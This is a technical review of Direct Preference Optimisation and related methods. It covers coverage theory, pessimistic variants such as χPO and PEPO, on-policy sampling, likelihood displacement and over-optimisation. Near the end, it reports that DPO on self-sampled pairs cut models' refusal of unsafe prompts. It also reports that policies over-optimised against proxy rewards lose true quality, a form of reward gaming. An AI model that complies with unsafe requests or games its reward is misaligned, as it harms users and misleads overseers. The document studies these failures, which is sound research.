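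The analysis assumes that preferences are cyclic and that every round of training reaches its exact optimum, which does not happen in real runs. To see how common cycles might be, Chen and colleagues built preference tables for 7,497 sets of four responses from the HelpSteer dataset, in which people rated each response on five qualities. Of these tables, 118 contained cycles. Because the tables compared each pair of responses on one quality chosen at random, this count is weak evidence of how often people's overall preferences are cyclic.

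## What proofs about coverage say that weighting cannot fix

Importance weights apply only to the pairs in a dataset, so they cannot correct for a response that is missing from it. Suppose the policy gives half its probability to a response that the sampler produces once in a billion tries. A dataset of 63,000 pairs holds 126,000 responses, and the chance that it includes this one is about 1 in 8,000. If the response did appear, its weight would be 500 million. This rare, enormous weight keeps the weighted average correct in expectation over the datasets a team might draw, but almost every actual dataset has no example of the response that makes up half of the policy's output.

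*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes how much policies that minimise the DPO loss can differ. Given one such policy, we can multiply its probabilities for all the responses in the data by a common factor and spread the remaining probability over the other responses in any way. The loss stays exactly the same, because the common factor cancels when DPO compares the two responses in a pair. The earlier IPO example is a special case, and as in that example, reweighting the pairs leaves the policies tied.

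They also work out how one gradient step changes a response's probability. The probability rises if the response wins a larger share of its comparisons than the policy currently implies, and falls if it wins a smaller share. At the first update, DPO implies 50% for every comparison, so a response that wins 40% of the time loses probability even if its opponents were all excellent and the policy normally writes something worse. The step is proportional to the gap between the two shares and to how often the response occurs in the data. Good responses that occur often therefore speed up learning, while a response outside the data gets no push in either direction.

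In that theorem, each response's log-ratio can change independently of the others. In a language model, however, responses share parameters and their probabilities must sum to one. When Kim, Bai and colleagues took one gradient step on a single pair, a response outside the data but similar in meaning to the chosen one also gained probability. Real training therefore changes the probabilities of unseen responses, but the data has no labels to show whether those changes are in the right direction.

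### A perfect fit with probability in the wrong place

Song and colleagues turned this freedom into a proof that DPO can fail. Their example has three possible responses, and the reference model, which also writes the training data, produces only the first two. They grant DPO more accuracy than its loss can deliver. The loss fixes only differences between rewards, but they assume that DPO's implicit reward matches the true reward of each response in the data, with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$. Now let the implicit reward fall short of the truth by exactly $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ on both responses. Both probabilities are then too small by the same factor:

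$$\pi(y_i) = \pi^*(y_i)\,e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}, \qquad i = 1, 2.$$

The optimal policy's probabilities for these two responses sum to one, so the missing share, $1 - e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$, must go to the third. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward shortfall of 0.01 moves 9.5% of the probability there, and a shortfall of 0.05 moves 39%. The DPO loss stays at its minimum in both cases because the difference between the two rewards is correct. Since the reference model gives the third response zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite and the regularised objective is minus infinity.

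In this example, the responses are sampled from the reference model, so every importance weight equals 1 at the first update. DPO can still fail even when the data initially match the policy's own outputs, because its loss restrains the policy only on the responses in the pairs.

Two features of the proof limit what it implies for real models. First, it relies on a probability of exactly zero, which a language model never gives a text. If the reference model wrote the third response once in a billion tries, a policy that wrote it 9.5% of the time would add about 1.7 to the KL divergence, which lowers the objective by only 0.17 at $\beta = 0.1$. The harm would then depend mainly on how bad the third response is. Second, the proof shows that a bad policy exists among those that fit the data, but not whether training would reach it. Song and colleagues ran a small simulation with 500 responses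 that shared no features and data that covered half of them. The average probability of the unseen half rose during DPO training.

They also prove a positive result. If global coverage holds with constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$, then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big),$$

where $J$ is the regularised objective. The trained policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so its shortfall cannot exceed the errors of that reward on two sets of responses, those of the optimal policy and its own. The assumption limits the errors only on the reference model's responses, and the change from one distribution to another multiplies them by at most $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$.

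This constant is enormous for language models. Global coverage must hold for every policy, including one that always writes the same text, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least 1 divided by the probability of the reference model's least likely response. If the reference model gives each token of even one 200-token response a probability of 0.5, $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ exceeds $10^{60}$. With a constant that large, the theorem's upper bound gives no useful assurance, but that isn't evidence that DPO does badly.

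### How much the bounded reward model helps

For reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, Song and colleagues prove a bound of the same form with a smaller constant. Suppose the reward model's outputs always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The trained policy's KL divergence from the reference model is then at most $2R'/\beta$, and

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}) = O\big(C_{\mathrm{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big),$$

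where $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$ is the local coverage constant for policies within that divergence. It never exceeds $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ and may be far smaller.

The online method's advantage depends on the reward limit $R'$. Song and colleagues acknowledge that without it, the online method would also fail on their three-response example, because a reward model could give the unseen response an unlimited reward and the policy would then produce only that response. They defend the assumption on the practical grounds that developers routinely clip or normalise the outputs of reward models, whereas DPO's implicit reward is a log-ratio with no natural limit.

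Large mistakes are still possible with a limit. Suppose $R' = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and an unseen response has a reference probability of one in a billion. If the reward model mistakenly gives this response $+1$ and everything else $-1$, the optimal policy for those rewards generates it 33% of the time. If the other responses get 0 instead, the probability is about 0.002%. The allowed KL divergence here is 20. Song and colleagues note that the largest probability ratio can grow exponentially with the divergence, so local coverage can also be very poor.

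An appendix to the same paper shows that DPO has the same guarantee as the online method if its search is restricted to policies within the same KL limit. In this theory, the constraint on the policy, rather than online training itself, separates the two methods. Enforcing the constraint requires new samples but no new labels. Song and colleagues use this idea in their algorithm, HyPO.

### When a model fills the gap correctly

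These worst cases treat unseen responses as unrelated to seen ones. In the previous section's example they are related, because one parameter controls a preference for length. Training on pairs of A and B gives $\theta = 2$, and the policy then writes C, which is in none of the pairs, 87% of the time. If C had a true reward of 4, this would be a correct extrapolation, since each step in length would add 2. But its true reward is 1, so the policy mostly writes a response that people like less than B. The pairs would be identical in either case, and every positive weighting of them gives $\theta = 2$.

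Song and colleagues show that when rewards are linear in known features, data that lack the best response can still determine its reward. DPO then makes that response more probable and the responses in the data less probable. They simulated this with 100 responses described by 16 features. The pairs covered 50 responses and left out the best one, yet both DPO and the online method learned to favour it. Coverage in such a model means that the data vary along every relevant feature, which is much easier to achieve than including every text. But nobody can list the features that determine a language model's implicit rewards, so a team cannot check this condition before training.

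### Guarantees that need coverage of one good policy

A more attainable goal than global coverage is to do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. Theorists call this a single-policy guarantee and usually measure the coverage of a policy $\pi$ by an average,

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

which is 1 for the reference model itself and 2 for a policy that always gives an answer the reference model writes half the time. The usual route to such a guarantee is pessimism, which means treating an estimated reward as lower where the data say little about it.

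Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build pessimism into DPO with a small change to the loss. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation or χPO, minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\mathrm{clip}\!\left[\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}\right) - \beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]\right), \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z.$$

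DPO uses $\phi(z) = \log z$ and does not clip the margin, whereas χPO keeps it within twice the largest possible reward, $R_{\max}$. For the pair in the first section's numerical example, the margin is 1.23 under χPO instead of 0.5, and the gradient weight is 0.23 instead of 0.38. Large increases in probability increase the margin more under χPO, so the policy has to change less to fit the preference labels.

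The extra $z$ comes from adding a chi-squared divergence penalty to the KL penalty. The chi-squared divergence is, up to a constant, the average squared deviation of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ from 1. It limits how much larger a reward error can be on the policy's responses than on the reference model's. The KL divergence does not. The new penalty also restrains the optimal policy more strongly. Under KL alone, a response can become up to about $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ times as likely as under the reference model, which is 22,000 for $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. With the chi-squared term, the limit is roughly $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$, or 11.

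An example with four responses shows the difference between DPO and χPO. The reference model writes a safe response, with reward 0.5, half the time. It writes each of two rare responses with probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of pairs, and a worthless one otherwise. One rare response has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, but the learner doesn't know which. In about one dataset in seven, neither rare response appears, and the fit may favour the one with reward 0. If it does, with $n = 10{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.05$, DPO gives that response 69% of the probability, while χPO gives it about 0.05%. Doubling $\beta$ nearly fixes DPO in this example, putting 98% of the probability on the safe response. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which DPO fails at every $\beta$.

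By the main theorem for χPO, the method comes within $\varepsilon$ of the expected reward of a policy $\pi$ after a number of pairs proportional to $C^{\pi}/\varepsilon^2$. The error bound also contains a factor of $e^{2R_{\max}}$, which is about 7.4 when the largest reward is 1 and about 22,000 when it is 5. The proof assumes that the data came from the reference model, that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the network can express the optimal policy, and that the implicit rewards are bounded. The best $\beta$ depends on $C^{\pi}$, which a team does not know. Without it, the number of pairs needed grows with the square of $C^{\pi}$.

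Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia-1b. With $\beta = 0.05$ and one pass over the data, the win rates were 56.5% for χPO and 55.8% for DPO, a difference within the noise. After four passes they were 48.0% and 38.0%. With a weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.005$, DPO fell from 14.7% after one pass to 0.5% after four, while χPO stayed between 50% and 53%. χPO thus mainly helps when training is long or the penalty is weak, and offers little to a team that already tunes DPO conservatively.

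The Bradley-Terry assumption matters for the theorem. Huang and colleagues prove that no offline method can have a single-policy guarantee for preferences that may form cycles. They construct two sets of preferences for which the data cover the best policy well, with a probability ratio of at most 2, but every offline method produces a clearly beatable policy on at least one of them, however many pairs it receives. This is because judging whether a policy is hard to beat requires data on its possible rivals as well as on the policy itself.

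### Pessimism when nobody knows who wrote the data

χPO's guarantee does not hold on UltraFeedback, because GPT-4 and other models wrote the responses. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, avoid this problem with an ensemble. Their method, PEPO, splits the preference pairs into $L$ separate parts and trains one small DPO adapter on each, with a slightly reduced target for the margin. To generate text, it scores each response by the lowest probability any of the models gives it, after a correction for each prompt. It then rescales the scores to sum to one. A response keeps a high probability only if all the models favour it.

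The guarantee again depends on how well the data cover the policy used for comparison, and it does not require knowing the sampler's probabilities. But the proof is for the tabular setting, in which every combination of prompt and response has its own parameter. The number of pairs required grows with the square of the number of possible responses, so it is impractically large for text. For a single prompt with 1,000 possible responses and 95% confidence, the theorem's formula for ensemble size gives 59 models, whereas two or three were enough for stable training in the experiments.

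Those experiments used UltraFeedback and measured win rates against each starting model, with every method at its best epoch. PEPO reached 76.1% with Llama and 87.2% with Mistral, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for χPO. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped. The large runs combined the models token by token, an approximation the theorem does not cover, so the results support the method more than the proof.

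Disagreement between models reveals missing data only if the models extrapolate differently. In the length example, splitting a large set of pairs of A and B into three parts would produce three models with $\theta \approx 2$. All three would write C about 87% of the time, so taking the minimum would change almost nothing. Language models that start from the same checkpoint might share errors like this. Barla and colleagues list a guarantee for general policies with an unknown sampler as an open problem.

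### Data that improve with the policy

Pessimism keeps the policy away from responses that are missing from the data. The alternative is to collect those responses. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse a simple version in which each round draws a batch of pairs from the current policy, gets them labelled, and fits DPO to that batch alone. Even a crude first fit moves the policy closer to the optimal one. Samples from the updated policy then cover the optimal policy better, so the same number of labels gives a more accurate fit.

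Let $r_k$ be the distance between the policy's parameters and the optimal ones after round $k$, and let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage of the optimal policy by any policy within distance $r$ of it. Coverage here compares the variation in features under the two policies. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, a batch of $n$ pairs gives

$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{C(r_k)}{n}.$$

This example uses $r_0 = 3$, $n = 100$ and $C(r) = e^{2r}$, a general upper bound from the paper. The last column shows an offline learner that draws all its pairs from the starting policy.

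| Pairs so far | On-policy distance | Coverage constant for next batch | Offline distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 403 | 3.00 |
| 100 | 2.01 | 56 | 2.01 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 4.4 | 1.42 |
| 300 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 1.16 |
| 400 | 0.12 | 1.3 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.11 | 1.3 | 0.90 |

The offline learner would need about 31,500 pairs to match the on-policy result. With batches of only 40, the first step would give a distance of 3.18, which is no improvement, and the policy would never start to improve. Batches of 40 are below the theorem's threshold, which is the batch size needed to reduce the distance given the starting policy's coverage. Above that threshold, the distance shrinks geometrically until it reaches a floor set by the batch size.

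For a target distance $\varepsilon$, the on-policy method needs about the larger of $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ and $1/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, again leaving out other factors. Kim, Yun and colleagues prove that an offline learner needs at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs in the worst case. This lower bound holds for any method of estimating the policy from the starting model's pairs, including any importance weighting. If another model wrote the pairs, that model's coverage replaces the starting policy's. Both kinds of learner need roughly $C$ pairs before they make any progress, so a policy that almost never produces a good answer still needs many pairs, even with fresh sampling.

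The proof assumes that the policy's logits are linear in fixed features, that the optimal policy belongs to this family, and that the labels follow the true Bradley-Terry preferences. If the labels come from a flawed judge, the policy converges to that judge's preferences. The theorem also requires the optimal policy to vary along every feature, which a narrow, confident policy might not do.

Kim, Yun and colleagues propose a second scheme that does not depend on the starting policy's coverage. It draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, computed in advance to vary along all the features. Two rounds are then enough. Deliberately diverse offline data can therefore replace much of the repeated sampling, but computing the fixed distribution exactly would mean going through every prompt and every possible response, which is infeasible for text.

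### Fresh responses with old labels

In practice, the new labels often come from a reward model trained on the original pairs. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle this raises. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, implies that processing a dataset cannot add information about its source. A reward model can therefore contain no more information about people's preferences than its training pairs do, and using it to label new responses adds none.

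Fitting a reward model and then finding its optimal policy provably gives the same answer as fitting the policy directly, for any coverage and any number of pairs, if three conditions hold. The reward model must be able to express the reward functions that policies imply through the DPO formula and no others, so that each reward function corresponds to one policy. Both optimisations must be exact, and the policy class must contain the solution. Song and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they limit the reward model's outputs but not DPO's implicit rewards, so their two methods search different sets of reward functions.

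Yet Swamy and colleagues found that online DPO beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points when they trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They started the reward model and the policy from the same checkpoint and trained both on the same preference pairs. For the online method, they drew 25 responses per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and worst with the same DPO loss, settings and number of steps as offline. The gap stayed about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the data. A round of online training, with no new human labels, also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO.

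Coverage seems to explain only part of this gap. Swamy and colleagues point out that both methods used the same regularisation in these runs, and that in other work, adding a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO narrows the gap without closing it. Song and colleagues also report that HyPO still falls short of full online training. Extra data did not explain the gap either, since nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely changed the win rate.

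Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. A reward model scores a finished text, whereas a policy must choose each word in light of all the ways the text could continue, so a simple rule for scoring can correspond to a complicated rule for writing. If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the reward model will need fewer labelled pairs to learn a good scoring rule than a policy would need to learn the matching writing rule. The online stage then uses computation to turn the scoring rule into a policy without more labels, while DPO has to learn the complicated rule directly from the pairs.

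Several results fit this account. Separate reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards and were better at picking the best of several new responses. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked almost as well as ones the same size as the policy, which suggests that the scoring rule is simple. Swamy and colleagues then tried to remove the difference in difficulty between writing and judging. With two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge, online training added at most about one point. In another test, they replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. Online training brought no gain in this test, where scoring requires knowing the human summary and anyone who knows it could write it out.

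These two tests are less decisive than they look. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so the pairs cover them much better, and the coverage theory would also predict a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model with no access to the human summary will score new responses inaccurately, and on almost any account of online training, inaccurate scores would help little. The steady gap across dataset sizes is compatible with the hypothesis, which predicts only that the gap should vanish with unlimited data. The success of small reward models is more direct evidence, though it comes from one summarisation task.

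The source of the new labels matters as much as the source of the responses. The convergence result of Kim, Yun and colleagues assumes that each batch has new judgements that follow the true preferences. A reward model trained on old pairs has to extrapolate when it scores a kind of answer those pairs lack, so its score may be wrong in the same way as DPO's implicit reward. To learn whether people like such an answer, a team has to sample it and get a new judgement from a person or from another source that doesn't depend on the old data.

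## How training moves probability away from the data

Coverage theory identifies the policies that fit a set of pairs equally well, but the path of training determines which of them a model becomes. The gradient of the DPO loss sets that path. Let $m$ be the margin, the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the loss. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities for the chosen and the rejected response. The reference model is frozen and has no gradient, so the chain rule gives

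$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\;\sigma(-m)\,(g_c - g_r).$$

Training steps in the opposite direction to this gradient, so the bracketed term raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the gradient weight from the first section's numerical example. It starts at 0.5 for every pair and falls to 0.007 at a margin of 5, so pairs that the policy already separates widely contribute little to the gradient. The factor $\beta$ scales every step equally.

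### How both responses can lose probability

The two pushes act on the same parameters, so they can interfere. A small step of size $s$ changes the two log-probabilities by

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_c) \approx s\,\big(\|g_c\|^2 - g_c\cdot g_r\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_r) \approx s\,\big(g_c\cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2\big).$$

The gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses grows by $s\,\|g_c-g_r\|^2$, which is never negative. But the chosen response loses probability whenever the inner product $g_c\cdot g_r$ exceeds $\|g_c\|^2$. Suppose $g_c$ has length 1, $g_r$ has length 2 and the cosine between them is 0.8. The inner product is then 1.6, so the log-probability of the chosen response changes by $-0.6s$ and that of the rejected response by $-2.4s$. The loss improves even though both responses become less likely, because the gap between them widens.

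This can happen only if $g_r$ has a larger norm than $g_c$. A long rejected response tends to have a large gradient because its tokens' gradients add up. Unlikely tokens also contribute more. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit (the raw score behind the probability) is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so it is 0.01 when $p = 0.99$ and 0.99 when $p = 0.01$. A rejected response from a very different model can therefore have a large gradient.

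In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

A small example shows how the catastrophic kind arises. A language model computes each token's logit as the dot product of a hidden state and a fixed vector for that token. Let the vectors be (1, 0) for "No", (1.5, 0.5) for "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes". If only the hidden state is trainable, training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves that state along the difference between their vectors, (−0.5, −0.5). Each unit of movement lowers the logit of "No" by 0.5 and that of "Never" by 1, but raises that of "Yes" by 0.5. "Yes" gains because "Never" is the more negative of the other two words, so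 moving away from it means moving towards "Yes". If "No", "Never" and "Yes" start with probabilities of 85%, 5% and 10%, then after four units they have probabilities of 13%, 0.1% and 86%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.598.

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model on the preferred one-word answers, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. When "No" was preferred to "Never", OLMo-1B's probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When "Yes" was preferred to "No", Llama-3-8B's probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes". Skipping the initial fine-tuning or replacing DPO with IPO gave similar results.

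For longer responses, their theory leads to a score for each pair, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^c_k,\; \sum_k h^r_k\Big\rangle - \Big\|\sum_k h^c_k\Big\|^2,$$

where $h^c_k$ and $h^r_k$ are the hidden states that predict the $k$-th tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. It makes the same comparison as the gradient condition above, with hidden states in place of gradients. Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher the score, the more the chosen responses lost, and the sets with low scores gained. The number of edits separating the two texts did not predict the loss.

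### A model that unlearned refusal from its own samples

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could do harm in an ordinary training run. They sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt from each of two chat models and had a judge model mark refusals as better than compliance. A separate reward model broke ties. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rates on test prompts fell similarly.

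The data were on-policy at the start, so initial response shift cannot explain the drop in refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and training favoured one over the other, as in the example of "No" and "Never". Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of compliant answers, also lowered the refusal rate. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, refusals increased. Adding an SFT loss on the chosen responses also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less than the filtering did.

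In this experiment, DPO caused displacement with pairs of the model's own answers, but not with human-labelled answers from a variety of other models. On-policy data therefore do not prevent displacement when the two responses are too similar. The result does not show that text from other models is better in itself, because the off-policy pairs also had different labels and probably more contrast between the two answers.

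### What the 3D-properties explain

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, reach a more favourable view of on-policy data. The name stands for a drastic drop in the likelihood of rejected responses, degradation into merely suppressing them, and dispersion of probability to unseen responses. Their argument starts from the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two probabilities:

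$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi_\theta(y_r)}{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi_\theta(y_c)} = -\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c)}{\pi_\theta(y_r)}.$$

As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to that probability grows without limit, while the derivative with respect to the chosen response's probability approaches zero. On-policy rejected responses start with a higher probability than off-policy ones, so they should take longer to reach this stage.

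Much of this imbalance comes from differentiating the loss with respect to probabilities, whereas training changes parameters. The derivatives with respect to the two *log*-probabilities are always equal in size, $\beta\sigma(-m)$. Converting them into derivatives with respect to probabilities divides each by its probability, which creates the ratio. Yan and colleagues find in an appendix that the token-level gradients of the two responses are on the same scale, but maintain that the effect still matters over a whole sequence.

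In one experiment, a small network was trained on four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which appeared in no preference pair. The probability of the chosen responses rose at first, but with prolonged training it fell and the probability of the unseen responses rose. When all the responses in the pairs began with a high probability, the best response peaked at a probability of about 0.6, and little moved to the unseen ones.

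The language-model experiment compared four combinations of response sources on mathematics problems. The chosen response was either on-policy, the best of eight samples from Baichuan2-33B as judged by GPT-4, or the dataset's own solution. The rejected response was either the worst of the eight samples or an answer from a small Qwen model. The table gives the change in log-probability per token for the 33B model and the average share of answers with full marks on two test sets.

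| Chosen / rejected responses | Chosen, change | Rejected, change | Full marks, 33B | Full marks, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | – | 44.5% | 32.2% |
| 33B model / 33B model | −0.003 | −0.004 | 47.5% | 37.1% |
| Dataset / 33B model | +0.158 | −0.073 | 44.2% | 32.9% |
| 33B model / Qwen | +0.002 | −0.313 | 44.5% | 28.3% |
| Dataset / Qwen | +0.057 | −0.078 | 46.6% | 26.8% |

On-policy pairs gave the best results, yet they were the only pairs whose chosen responses became less likely. The 13B model showed the same pattern. A drop in the likelihood of chosen responses is therefore not a reliable sign of failure here.

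Yan and colleagues attribute the advantage to the slow decline of the rejected responses, which was slowest with on-policy pairs. The other rows do not fit this explanation well. In the 13B runs, the rejected responses fell by 0.31 per token with dataset solutions and the 33B model's samples, by 0.17 with the 33B model's samples and Qwen answers, and by 0.12 with dataset solutions and Qwen answers. Accuracy was higher where the fall was larger. The 13B model trained on the 33B model's samples rather than its own, so only the 33B runs test on-policy data.

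There is a simple reason for the fall with on-policy pairs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, discuss the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big) \le 0.$$

Any change from the reference model must make that model's own samples less likely on average. The best of eight samples can still become more likely, but they have little room to do so. Textbook solutions have more room because they start out less likely. Under the 33B model, the dataset's solutions started at a log-probability of −1.43 per token, compared with −0.36 for the model's own chosen samples.

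### Weakening the push on rejected responses

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same ratio of derivatives and call the imbalance the root cause of DPO's weaknesses. In a simulation with 100 responses arranged on a line, they compared DPO with a loss whose two derivatives have equal size. When the pairs were drawn uniformly from all responses, DPO's strongest updates could fall far from both the policy's usual responses and the best ones. The two losses behaved similarly when the pairs were drawn from the policy, which suggests that the imbalance matters mainly under response shift.

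Their analysis assumes, however, that the gradients of different responses' logits are orthogonal. This excludes the overlap that causes displacement in Razin and colleagues' analysis, so training on a single DPO pair always raises the chosen response's probability. In the introduction, they also attribute the overestimation of responses outside the data to the imbalance, but one of their theorems shows that DPO can overestimate these responses less than a balanced loss does.

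One remedy, Balanced-DPO, multiplies the two log-ratios by weights that add up to one and gives the larger weight to the more probable response. On a safety dataset, a Llama model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.78 for helpfulness with Balanced-DPO, compared with −0.69 with DPO. Its harm score, where lower is better, was −4.13 compared with −1.94. When the two responses are equally probable, both weights are one half, which is equivalent to halving $\beta$ in ordinary DPO. Some of the improvement may therefore come from weaker regularisation.

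Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, make a simpler change, multiplying only the rejected log-ratio by a factor $f$ slightly below 1. Their theorem follows the one-step calculation above. Compared with DPO, the chosen log-probability gains in proportion to $(1-f)\,g_c\cdot g_r$, while the gap changes in proportion to $(1-f)(g_c\cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2)$. For a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback test pairs, the first quantity was positive for 71.4% of pairs and the second negative for 81.7%. Lowering $f$ therefore usually helps the chosen response keep its probability but makes the gap smaller than under DPO.

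The benefit for answer quality was small. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4o scored out of ten, Llama-3-8B got 6.51 with DPO, 6.74 with $f = 0.9$ and 6.12 with $f = 0.5$. With $f = 0.95$, perplexity on the chosen test responses, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. But the MT-Bench score at that setting was slightly lower than DPO's for Llama and equal to it for Qwen2-7B, so keeping the chosen responses likely doesn't necessarily improve answers. DPO-Shift beat DPO in direct comparisons, but the judge was instructed to reward closeness to the dataset's reference answer, which favours a method that stays near the chosen text.

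### Does the gradient vanish for improbable responses?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P²-DPO*, give a different reason for avoiding off-policy data. They argue that as the reference model's probability for a chosen response approaches zero, the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ goes to infinity, so the weight $\sigma(-m)$ goes to zero and the model learns nothing from the pair.

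The numerator and denominator are equal at the first update, so the gradient weight is one half, however improbable the response is. The claim that the gradient vanishes assumes that the numerator stays fixed while the denominator shrinks. Zhang and colleagues found that human-corrected pairs agreed much less well with the base model than the model's own pairs did, but they did not measure the gradient weights, so their result does not support the claim.

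A weaker version of the claim holds later in training. A chosen response with a log-probability of −2 can gain at most 2, which adds 0.2 to the margin at $\beta = 0.1$. A response that starts at −300 can gain 50, which adds 5 to the margin and reduces the pair's weight to 0.007. Training on that pair then almost stops, although the response's log-probability is still −250 and the policy will practically never generate it.

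Yan and colleagues' runs suggest that such gains are realistic. When the rejected responses came from the 33B model, the log-probability of the dataset's solutions rose by 0.158 per token. For a 200-token solution, this is a gain of about 32, which adds 3.2 to the margin at their $\beta$ of 0.1 and would alone lower the weight to 0.04. The gradient shrinks because the pair has already reached its target for relative change. The pair has affected training by then, although the target can be far too small to make a foreign response usable.

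### When lower likelihood accompanies a better answer

Correct learning can also lower probability across all the data, as in the case of linear rewards described earlier. Song and colleagues prove this in Proposition 6.1 using a uniform reference model and three responses with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The reward weights printed in the proof, 10 and 1, make the first response the best. For the example to work, they must be swapped, which gives true rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10.

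Suppose the data compare only the first two responses. In these data, moving halfway from the first feature to the second adds 4.5 to the reward. Because the policy is linear, moving the rest of the way adds another 4.5. With $\beta = 1$, DPO then gives the three responses probabilities of 0.01%, 1.1% and 98.9%. The chosen response has fallen from 33% to 1.1%, and the policy almost always produces the best response, which was not in the training data.

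In both Song and colleagues' example and the "No", "Never" and "Yes" example, training continues along the direction from the rejected response to the chosen one and overshoots it. The true reward keeps rising along that direction in Song and colleagues' example but not in the other. The likelihoods of the training responses look alike in both cases, so telling good extrapolation from bad requires sampling from the new policy and judging the samples.

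### Over-optimisation in DPO-type methods

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how a policy's quality changes as it is optimised for high scores from a separate reward model. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people to label the training data for a second, imperfect reward model. Optimising too hard against the second model's scores can lower the policy's gold score.

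DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found a similar rise and fall. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third loss called SLiC, each with seven values of $\beta$. Win rates, with GPT-4 as judge, first rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. With weak penalties, the best result often came after a quarter of the first pass over the data. The 1B model deteriorated soonest, and IPO was the least affected loss. A formula from Gao and colleagues' work fitted the win rates well:

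$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants.

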